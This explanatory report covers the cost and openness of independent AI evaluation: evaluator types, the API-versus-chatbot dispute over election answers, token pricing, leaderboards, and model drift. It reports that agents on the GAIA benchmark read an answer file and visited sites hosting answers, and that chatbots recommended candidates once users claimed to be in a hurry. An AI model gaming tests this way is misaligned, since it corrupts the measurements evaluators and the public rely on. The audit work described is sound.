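# The Economics and Openness of Independent AI Evaluation

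## What independent AI evaluation is and who carries it out

Independent AI evaluation, or third-party evaluation, is the testing of an AI system by a body that did not build it and does not take direction on methods or conclusions from its developer (for example OpenAI, Anthropic or Google). Most of the systems tested are large language models, which produce text in reply to text, and products built on them, such as chatbots. Evaluators measure how well a model solves problems, how often it gets facts wrong, whether it treats some groups of people worse than others, and what damage people could do by misusing it. Buyers, insurers and regulators rely on the results because few of them could run the tests themselves.

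Auditors classify testers by their independence from the developer. A developer that tests its own model is the first party. A contractor that the developer hires and directs is a second party. A third party chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, and found that 68% were internal. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) warned that claims about audits by any of the three parties are hard to verify while auditing remains poorly defined.

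In practice, the labels overlap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large developers, uses "third-party assessors" for firms that a developer engages to complement its internal teams. Such a firm may still be independent if its contract lets it choose its methods and reach its own conclusions, but if the client picks the tests and edits the findings, the firm is a contractor, whatever it is called.

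Most outside evaluators have no contract with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Developers grant deeper access through private agreements, and a few outsiders now work inside the companies as embedded evaluators.

### From a prompt to a score

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a tester asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude when Michigan's 4th congressional district would vote and how to take part. Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

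Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model makes that kind of mistake. She writes 200 similar questions and takes the correct answers from state election offices. Her questions and a rule for scoring the replies form a benchmark. She then writes a harness, the code that sends each question to the model, collects the reply and scores it. The harness reaches the model through an API, a paid interface that lets outside software send requests and receive answers. The developer charges for every token the model reads or writes. A token is a piece of text, often only part of a word. The Michigan question is about 20 tokens long, and a full reply is perhaps several hundred.

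A few lines of code can score a multiple-choice reply by comparing letters. Free text is harder to score, so evaluators commonly give the reply and the correct answer to a second language model, known as a judge, to check whether they agree. For example, a reply that gives a later deadline than the correct answer scores zero. If 170 of 200 replies pass, the score is 85%. A run is one pass of one model through the whole benchmark with one group of settings, and the run record is the stored prompts, replies, scores and settings.

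A model that answers from memory will miss a deadline that changed last month, so the evaluator may add a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. The model can then search the web, open the election office's page and check a date before answering. A model working this way is called an agent, and each attempt at a task is called a rollout. Two rollouts of the same task can end differently, because the agent may open a different page the second time. Five runs of the benchmark would give 1,000 rollouts, each using far more tokens than a plain reply because the agent has to read the pages it opens. The score now describes the model and the scaffold together, so a better search tool could raise it without any change to the model.

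Terminology varies in the field. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for a single set of test items, which others would call a "benchmark". It uses "testing run" for a session made up of several sets, which others would call an "evaluation". The network also advises evaluators who use a model to grade answers to check its grades against those of human graders on a sample, and to keep its records along with those of the model under test.

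### The kinds of evaluator

Benchmark trackers, such as the company Artificial Analysis, run the same tests on many models and publish the rankings. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test, which measures how reliable a model's knowledge is across many fields, still separates models clearly. When a Stanford University group tested seven systems in spring 2026, their scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, all seven scored between roughly 92% and 96%, so it does little to distinguish them.

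Academic groups like the one at Stanford more often start from a question about method. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked whether a score obtained through an API holds for the chatbot that the public uses.

Nonprofit safety evaluators look for severe dangers. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Donations fund most of its work. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens from them.

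Journalists and campaign groups tend to test what an ordinary user would see, sometimes with no special software. NPR entered the same prompts into five chatbots while posing as three New York voters: a liberal, an independent and a conservative. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but when the supposed voter claimed to be in a hurry, all except Google's Gemini listed some to consider. Start-ups do similar work. Forum AI, co-founded in 2025 by a former head of news partnerships at Meta, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics and graded the replies with its own AI model, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

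Government institutes also evaluate AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models and releases tools that other evaluators can use. It belongs to the International Network, a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. In 2025, AISI led a joint test of AI agents with its counterpart in Singapore.

### Three conditions of independence

Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in that joint test. Its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. No document shows that Kenya ran a model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use the case to ask what an evaluator needs beyond being included.

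Under one definition, an AI evaluation is independent when evaluators can use their own judgment about methods and what the results mean, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from the organizations that supply the infrastructure. Infrastructure here means computing power, access to models, test data, software, and the money and agreements that keep these available. The usual definition considers only the developer's influence, while this one also counts a cloud company that lends the computers as a possible source of pressure.

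Independent evaluators must be free to form and publish their own judgments. They must also be able to run and repeat tests, and their institution must last long enough to follow AI systems over time. Adan and colleagues treat all three conditions as necessary because an evaluator can easily meet one without the others. For example, a research group may be free to publish whatever it likes but depend on computing credits that will soon expire, while a well-equipped laboratory may have signed a contract that restricts what it can say.

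The team then examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and recorded who designed each one and who controlled its infrastructure. Where Africans led the design but outsiders controlled the infrastructure, the team rated no project's independence above "partial". The two projects rated "high" were one by Sunbird AI in Uganda, which bought its computing with a foundation grant, and SAfriSenti in South Africa, which relied mainly on university hardware and volunteers. The sample is small, and the team counts the ability to run tests as part of independence, so it acknowledges that the link between infrastructure control and independence is partly true by definition.

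Canada is richer than Kenya, but neither country has a documented run of any model across three joint exercises of the government network, so national income alone cannot explain who gets to run the tests. The documents do not show whether Canada preferred not to run them.

The scheme is also useful for evaluators elsewhere. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls for the funded period, and a provider's credits as only partly under its control. By this measure, METR's control over its resources is mixed, because its donors are not the companies it studies but those companies supply some of its tokens.

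### What developers and outsiders report

How much outside testing adds depends on what developers already disclose. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued at model release with 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, a developer reported results for both its own model and other companies' models.

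The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labelers and content moderators. A 0 meant no evaluation, a 1 a vague mention, a 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and a 3 enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context. Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

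That gap probably overstates the difference. The team searched for third-party work subject by subject and kept only leaderboards and peer-reviewed papers, so nearly everything it found had an evaluation to describe, while a developer's report with nothing on a subject scored zero. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not whether its method was sound. And the sample leaves out reports that METR, AISI and others wrote in cooperation with developers, because those deal with matters such as biological weapons rather than the seven subjects.

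The gaps within the developers' reports are harder to excuse. Only about 8% of the reports mentioned data and moderation labor. The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the same quarter of 2025. Developers once reported such figures, so they were evidently able to. In ten interviews with staff at companies and nonprofits that build models, one person called the environment "a touchy subject" on which firms would rather stay silent, and another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

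Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. Anyone with access to a model can test its replies for bias, and third parties do this in more depth than developers. But nobody outside the company can count its data labelers or measure its electricity use. Third parties also favor well-known models, concentrating on American ones and then Chinese ones, so less popular models get little scrutiny from anyone.

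### The API and the chatbot

An outside tester must also choose which form of a system to test, since one model may be available through a website, an API and other companies' products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers said they need to know which channel a person used before they can fix a reported flaw.

The choice caused a dispute in the autumn of 2026. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy, had the political consultancy Dewey Square Group test seven chatbots on questions that voters ask: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. NPR reported that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in the October data were inaccurate or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Dewey Square does not develop chatbots,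 but it has a commercial interest in the subject. One of its principals told Marketplace in *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates increasingly ask for help with what AI tells people about them.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had done part of the work through an API, where some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. IFPG answered that, in a separate internal study, it had found Claude's API and web replies comparable.

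The objection has a real basis. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company's apps begin every conversation with standing instructions, which include up-to-date information, and that updates to these instructions do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version, used in some chats without web search, but not the versions used in chats with web search. An outside tester therefore cannot fully reproduce the app.

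The difference may not have helped Claude. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API and the web interface, within seconds of each other, and repeated each prompt five times. Across nine benchmarks, the systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points lower on the web than through the API, the opposite of what Anthropic's objection implies. Rankings also changed. On a test of social bias, for example, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% on the web. Adding approximate copies of the hidden instructions to the API requests barely changed the gap in accuracy.

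This evidence does not settle the voting case. None of the nine benchmarks concerned elections, and the Stanford team excluded web search from its comparison as far as it could, although a chatbot may need to search to find a current deadline. The team also could not confirm that the website and the API were serving the same model. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI shopping advice, is more relevant here because it examined the web sources behind the answers. ChatGPT relied mostly on editorial and review sites in its consumer interface, and more on manufacturers and brands through the API. The sources behind election answers could differ in the same way, making those answers better or worse. An average gap of 3.4 points is small compared with an error rate of one in three, but the largest gap that Wang and colleagues measured was 28.4 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test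 of whether models side too readily with the user. IFPG's comparison is the most relevant evidence, and it would be more convincing if outsiders could check it.

Testers know about the problem and use APIs anyway. In early 2024, experts and election officials put voting questions to five models through APIs, and AP noted in *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) that people don't use chatbots exactly this way. Testers rely on APIs largely for practical reasons. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes research through the chat interface as difficult and costly. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 queries in any three hours to respect the providers' limits and avoid triggering their bot defenses. To make repeated testing feasible at that pace, they cut six of their benchmarks from a combined 28,659 questions to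 858.

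## What a single evaluation costs

An evaluator who tests a model through an API pays for every token, so the cost of one run depends mainly on how much the model reads and writes. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2026) estimated that running GPQA-Diamond, a short set of difficult science questions, cost a median of 8 cents among models that had at some point offered the best value. By contrast, one pass of a leading model through a suite of ten benchmarks cost nearly $10,000 in June 2026.

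### The bill for one run

Developers charge one price for the text a model reads (input tokens) and a higher one for the text it writes (output tokens). Output includes the model's reasoning, which is the working text it produces before its answer. Agents complicate the bill because at every step the scaffold sends the model the whole history of the task again. To avoid processing the same text repeatedly, developers keep it in temporary storage called a cache. They may charge a little extra to store a token, but they charge much less to read it again. The cost C of one run is then:

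C = Σ (U·u + W·w + R·r + O·o) + G + E

The capital letters in the parentheses are token counts for one task: U for uncached input, W for input written to the cache, R for input read from the cache and O for output. The lowercase letters are the matching prices per token, and Σ means the sum over all tasks. G is the cost of grading, including any judge model, and E is the cost of the test environment, such as rented computers where an agent runs code.

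Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, cost $10 per million tokens of uncached input, $12.50 for cache writes, $0.25 for cache reads and $50 for output. Suppose an agent using it takes 50 steps on a task. The first request is 10,000 tokens long, and each step adds 1,000 tokens that the model writes and 1,000 that its tools return. The last request is 108,000 tokens long, but because the model rereads the history at every step, it reads 2.95 million tokens in total. Without a cache, the input would cost $29.50 and the output $2.50, or $32 together. With a cache, the evaluator pays $1.35 to store the history, $0.71 to read it back and $2.50 for output, or $4.56 together. An estimate that ignored caching would therefore be about seven times the actual cost.

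Grading can cost almost nothing, or it can cost more than running the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a benchmark of office software tasks that needs no judge model, because code inspects the final state of the simulated apps. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on long professional documents, and a judge checks the answers against 1,275 criteria in total. The company runs every task five times, which makes 6,375 verdicts for each model. For AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated business projects, the company picks one judge from a panel of three leading models for each verdict. Using all three would cost about three times as much.

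### A leading model on a public index

Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks into a single score, the Intelligence Index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 for its release, it ran the model at five effort settings, which control how much the model reasons and works before it finishes. At low effort the model wrote 13.1 million output tokens and scored 58. At maximum effort it wrote 143.7 million and scored 66. At $50 per million, the output alone comes to about $655 in the first case and $7,185 in the second. (The true amounts are slightly lower, because Anthropic's safety system passed some requests to cheaper models, which wrote about 4% of the output.)

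Artificial Analysis mainly measures cost per task, which was $3.76 at maximum effort. This figure is a weighted average, so multiplying it by the number of tasks does not give the cost of a full run. The company averages the cost of a task within each benchmark, then weights the benchmarks by their share of the index. In the current version, a set of 3,000 short factual questions and a set of 91 AA-Briefcase tasks each make up 15% of the index, so one AA-Briefcase task counts 33 times as much as one factual question. In July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an AA-Briefcase task cost $17.79 with Claude Opus 5 and $22.30 with Claude Fable 5. At those rates, all 91 tasks cost about $1,600 with Opus 5 and $2,000 with Fable 5.

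Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cache reads by 75%. The cut saved about $1.40 per task, which implies that the model read about 1.9 million cached tokens per task on average. But Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, which more than cancelled the saving. At the second-highest effort setting, "xhigh", it scored 65 on the index at $2.72 per task. Raising the effort to the highest setting added one point and increased the cost by 38%.

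The choice of tasks affects cost as much as the price of tokens does. By the time it introduced version 5.0 of the index in October 2026, Artificial Analysis had added AA-Briefcase, long scientific tasks and a test in which agents change real open-source software. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports a cost of $10.85 per task at xhigh effort on this version, four times the September figure, although Anthropic's input and output prices had not changed. The score at that setting fell from 65 to 50 because the tasks were harder. Costs and scores from different versions of the index are therefore not comparable.

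The November update, version 5.0.1, changed only the grading of some physics problems. Newer models are also cheaper per token. Anthropic's list prices for Claude Fable 5.2 are $8 per million tokens for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads, each 20% less than for Fable 5.1. The cost of an evaluation will fall by that much only if the new model uses no more tokens than the old one. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, also released in November, cost about 17% less per task than Gemini 4 Carbon and scored slightly higher.

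### What a full run costs

A full run of Claude Fable 5 through the index cost $9,940 when the model launched in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, which used Artificial Analysis's data. About $2,200 of that went to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects. Artificial Analysis (2026) called this the most it had spent on that test for any model.

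A week after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index. It began to include cached input in its cost figures, replaced three benchmarks with newer versions and dropped a fourth. A cached token for Fable 5 cost a tenth as much as an uncached one, so counting the cache would probably lower the total. The new benchmarks would also have changed the total, so the launch figure is a poor guide to the cost of later versions of the index.

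A published total also leaves out part of the expense. Artificial Analysis calculates the cost of a full run from the tested model's own tokens and counts each task once. But it runs some tasks three or five times to reduce the effect of chance, and it also pays for judge models and for the sandboxes (isolated computers) in which agents work. The published totals are useful for comparing models, but repeating the work would cost more.

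Cheap models are still available. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task and scored 44, while Fable 5 cost $3.25, about 80 times as much, and scored 60. Evaluators who can choose which models to test can therefore keep their costs low, but those who want to know what the best models can do have to pay the higher price.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The most detailed public accounts of agent testing come from an academic project led from Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's leaderboard, HAL, which compares models, scaffolds and benchmarks together. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 each.

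Before HAL existed, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take weeks more. The team wrote a common harness that spreads the tasks over hundreds of rented virtual machines, records every request to a model and adds up the cost. This cut the running time from weeks to hours but did not make the tokens cheaper. One run of ScienceAgentBench, which consists of data analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while one run of Online Mind2Web, in which agents carry out tasks on websites, cost more than $450. The team did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected this to cost about $20,000, half of what it spent on everything else.

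Higher spending often brought no gain in accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, OpenAI's GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct solved 42% of the 300 tasks for $171, or about $1.36 per solved task. Claude Sonnet 4 with another scaffold, Browser-Use, solved 40% for $1,577, or about $13.14 per solved task. The accuracy gap was larger on GAIA, a test of general research questions. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), one agent on HAL scored 28.5% for $2,828, and another scored 57.6% for $1,686. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper run did at least as well as the most expensive one.

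Token prices, token use and scaffolds all affect these comparisons. A million output tokens cost $75 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a cheap model can use far more tokens and still cost less. Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's did better with SeeAct, so an evaluator who tests every model with the same scaffold may pay more for some models and also underrate them.

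Kapoor and colleagues also compared the same model at lower and higher reasoning settings. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. The abstract describes this as a fall in accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. The finding also has limited relevance to current models because the high setting for the Claude models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The team ran each combination once, so chance could explain small differences. HAL has since paused tests of new models to work on reliability, but later results from Artificial Analysis show a more regular pattern. On version 5.0 of the index, Fable 5.1 scored 38, 43, 47, 50 and 49 at its five effort settings, from lowest to highest.

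The team spent some of the money on results it had to discard. After paying for a set of customer service tests, it found that the scaffold included examples from the benchmark itself, so the agents had in effect seen some of the answers. An invalid run costs as much as a valid one, and an evaluator may discover the error only by reading the records afterwards.

### Benchmarks that train models or replicate research

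In some benchmarks, the agent has to train AI models or repeat the experiments in a scientific paper. Computing, which the evaluator pays for by the hour, is then a large part of the bill. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, collected cost estimates for several such tests. It assumed an hourly price of $2.50 for an H100, a powerful Nvidia processor used in data centers, and $1.50 for the smaller A10.

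| Benchmark | What one evaluation involves | Processor time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven research engineering tasks of up to 8 hours | 56 to 336 H100-hours | $140 to $840, computing only |
| ResearchGym | Five research projects, three attempts at each | About 360 hours | $540 to $1,260 |
| The Well | One new model design on 16 scientific datasets | 960 H100-hours | $2,400 |
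| MLE-bench | 75 data science competitions of 24 hours each | 1,800 A10-hours | $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 machine learning papers | 240 A10-hours | $9,500 |

Running MLE-bench, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, involves paying for both processors and tokens. The processors cost $2,700. OpenAI's test of o1-preview also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens, which roughly doubled the total. A newer model would have a different token cost, but the agent would still get 24 hours on a processor for each competition, so a fall in token prices can reduce only about half of the total.

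The Well tests neural networks that simulate physical systems such as fluids and exploding stars. To evaluate a new design, a researcher must train it on each of 16 datasets at five learning rates, which control how quickly the network changes during training. That makes 80 training sessions of 12 hours each. If she needed the network for only one dataset, a single session might be enough, so evaluating the design takes about 80 times as much computing as training it for one use.

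Most of the cost of running PaperBench is for tokens. An agent based on OpenAI's o1 model used about $400 worth per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. A judge model then marked the work against 8,316 criteria. With the small model o3-mini as judge, this cost $66 per paper, or $1,320 in total. With o1 as judge, it would have cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, twice as much as the agent. OpenAI also made a version, costing about $4,200, in which the agent writes the code but nobody runs it. Hugging Face reports that OpenAI built this version because many groups could not afford the full test, but it does not test whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

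### Why the same score gets cheaper while the frontier gets more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues measured how quickly evaluation costs change. They took the number of tokens that models had used on three benchmarks, as recorded by the research group Epoch AI, and multiplied them by prices that Artificial Analysis had listed between April 2024 and November 2025. For each benchmark they then fitted an equation of this form:

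log(cost of the run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit of a score s is log(s / (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The coefficient c measures how cost changes over time among models with the same score. The team fitted the equation to models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the factor was 4.7, but with only 13 data points the 90% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means that costs rose, so the software data don't rule out flat or rising costs. The team attributes a decline of about threefold a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between providers.

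Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. The two trends are compatible. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the next record takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. The exact rate is uncertain because each benchmark had only five to seven record-holding models.

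Artificial Analysis's figures for 2026 show both trends. In June, Claude Fable 5 led the index. In late July, less than seven weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 to Fable 5's 62 and cost $2.34 per task instead of $3.14, about a quarter less. In September, Fable 5.1 raised the record to 66, at $3.76 per task. The rise since late 2025 is steeper. At that time, a full run of the index cost $1,498 with Claude Opus 4.5, $1,201 with Gemini 3 Pro and $859 with GPT-5.1, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. About half a year later, a full run with Fable 5 cost $9,940, more than six times the highest of these, though part of the increase comes from changes to the index.

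Falling prices help evaluators less than they help ordinary customers. A customer who needs a certain level of ability can switch to a newer, cheaper model. An evaluator usually has to test a particular model, and developers rarely change a model's price after release. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change among the proprietary models in their data. There are exceptions, such as OpenAI's o3, whose price fell by 80% after its release. But an evaluator who waits for a discount publishes after people have been using the model for months.

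In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimates that thorough and timely testing of the most advanced models may cost millions of dollars a year. The same abilities soon become cheap enough for many more people to use, including any who would misuse them, so an expensive test today may be the only warning of what will be widely available later. Cottier estimates that the price of a given ability falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a slower fall, partly because they count the extra tokens that newer models use for reasoning. A slower fall would give governments and companies more time to act on the warning.

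### How the score depends on the budget

Part of the progress on benchmarks comes from higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a GPQA-Diamond run constant, scores improved about half as fast as they did without that control. A score therefore means little unless the reader also knows the evaluator's budget for the run.

METR describes a model's score as a curve, s(x), where x is the amount spent. Evaluators usually choose one amount and report the score at that point. This works well if the curve has already flattened, but if it is still rising, an evaluator who spent more would get a higher score from the same model. On version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index, for example, Fable 5.1 scored 38 at low effort, which cost $4.47 per task, and 50 at xhigh effort, which cost $10.85 per task.

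The budget can also change the ranking. In September, Fable 5.1 at maximum effort was five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 61 at maximum effort. At low effort, Fable 5.1 would have been three points behind. Both comparisons are valid, but a buyer who plans to use the cheaper setting needs the second one.

An evaluator can report more than a single point on the curve in several ways. She can keep raising the budget until the score stops improving, although for some tasks it never does. She can also fix a target score and report the smallest budget that reaches it. Where people have done the same tasks, she can divide the human cost of reaching that score by the model's cost. METR also uses an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person who has the same amount to spend. If an agent does better than an expert when each has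 $100, equals the expert at $2,000, and does worse at every higher budget, its expenditure horizon is $2,000. METR thinks that on most tasks today, agents do better with small budgets and people do better with large ones.

Evaluators sometimes keep the budget low on purpose. Britain's AI Security Institute limited agents to 2.5 million tokens in one series of tests, because without the limit they succeeded too often for the institute to estimate how long a task they could handle. The limit made it possible to compare models, but the results understate what the agents could do with a larger budget, which matters if the test is meant to find dangerous abilities.

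Measuring the whole curve is expensive because the evaluator may need a separate run for each budget. An agent's score after the first hour of a long run may not match its score from a one-hour run, since an agent that expects a week of work may plan differently from one that expects an hour. METR recommends telling both agents and people their budget and how their work will be scored. It also advises counting every expense, so if an agent improves a program by running experiments, x should include the cost of those experiments as well as the tokens.

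### Tasks, human comparisons and staff

The formula for a run leaves out the cost of creating the benchmark. Writing the tasks, checking the answers and building the harness can cost a small group far more than the tokens. *AI4Math* is a benchmark of 105 university-level mathematics problems written in Spanish, each with one final answer and a worked solution. *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs* reports that the benchmark's creators spent about $1,750 on prizes at an event where participants wrote problems, and $290 on computing, mostly for API use. The total of about $2,040 is less than $20 per problem.

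That total excludes salaries. The team estimates that three full-time people could repeat the project in three to four months, or 9 to 12 person-months. If each person cost $4,000 a month, which would be too low in some countries and too high in others, staff would add $36,000 to $48,000, roughly 20 times the direct expenses. The direct expenses were low because the questions were short and the event brought in authors for a modest prize fund. A benchmark of day-long professional tasks would need experts to write the tasks and many more tokens to run them.

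Comparisons with people add another expense. For RE-Bench, METR collected 71 attempts by human experts at the seven research engineering tasks. With a limit of eight hours per attempt, that is up to 568 hours of skilled work, or $56,800 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour, compared with a few hundred dollars of computing for an agent's single pass. But METR can reuse the human results for every new model, so the cost per model falls as it tests more. The same is true of the tasks and the harness, as long as the benchmark remains difficult enough to be informative.

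A harness also needs maintenance. During the HAL project, OpenAI removed an API option for two models, which broke several scaffolds that the team then had to repair. Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replaced a model with another version under the same name without announcing it. Providers also withdraw models that evaluators use as judges. Artificial Analysis had to choose a new judge for its factual knowledge test in 2026 after Google withdrew the old one, and it has since replaced that judge too.

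## Why tests are repeated and what repetition costs

A run measures one version of a model, at one setting, on one day. The same agent may score differently the next time by chance, so an evaluator needs several runs close together. She also needs a new set of runs later if the developer releases a new model or adds an effort setting, if the company that operates the API alters the model behind it, or if someone finds errors in the benchmark. Each new set again requires several runs, so the two kinds of repetition multiply the cost. Developers also withdraw old models, after which evaluators can no longer repeat tests on them.

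### New models, new settings and corrected benchmarks

Anthropic alone released Claude Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026. Evaluators struggle to keep up with this pace. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) first covered models released up to January 2026. The researchers added four newer models for the final version but, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, had not yet been able to test Claude Opus 4.8.

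Each effort setting also needs its own runs. On a set of programming contest problems, Princeton University's *HAL* lists OpenAI's o4-mini at 53.1% for $24.60 with low effort and at 64.8% for $77.28 with high effort.

Corrections to a benchmark can change scores just as much. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code scaffold scored 77.8% on it under automatic grading and 95.5% after the Princeton team checked the grades by hand. In τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, and accuracy rose for all models. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, uses a further revision, from 2026, of the airline and retail tasks.

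The software around a benchmark can also distort scores. When the Princeton team audited its scaffold for the GAIA research questions, it found that agents could read a file containing the correct answers. They could also see the benchmark's name in file paths, and some went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. Other faults held the agents back, such as a missing software component that made them fail every task involving an Excel file. The team fixed these problems, but scores from before and after such repairs are comparable only if someone reruns the old models.

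### Changed and withdrawn models

The HAL team found that the model behind an API may change while the API keeps the same name. The operator may retrain the model, compress it to save money or move it to different processors. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. Every hour, the team sent the letter "x" and asked for a one-token reply, along with the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the team compared averages over successive 24-hour windows and flagged only large and unusual shifts.

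The team watched 189 model endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) for a combined 42.8 years and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that other companies can host them. None occurred on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The rate is therefore better evidence about companies that host other developers' models than about the leading developers' own APIs.

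No provider confirmed a change. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from a new processor, and some shifts may have had little effect on benchmark scores, so an alarm is best treated as a reason to rerun a test.

At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint. Asking the model 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 and detect small changes less reliably. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but its creator stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The main limitation of the cheap method is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM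 APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the replies, and tests it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. The method uses prompts whose answers change noticeably after even a tiny change to the model.

Evaluators can't repeat a test on a provider's service after the provider withdraws the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models it tested had disappeared from the service it used by mid-July 2026. One of them was Gemma 3 12B, which had ranked second. Google publishes that model's parameters, so another evaluator could still host a copy, but outside evaluators can't do this with a proprietary model. Medical research is especially exposed because it relies heavily on proprietary models. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review of more than 4,600 studies of language models in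 clinical medicine, in which OpenAI's models made up about 66% of those tested.

### How uncertain a score is

Suppose a benchmark has n tasks and the evaluator runs it k times. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that the model would get with unlimited tasks of the same kind and unlimited attempts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides its square into two parts:

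SE² = (between-task variance) / n + (within-task variance) / (n × k)

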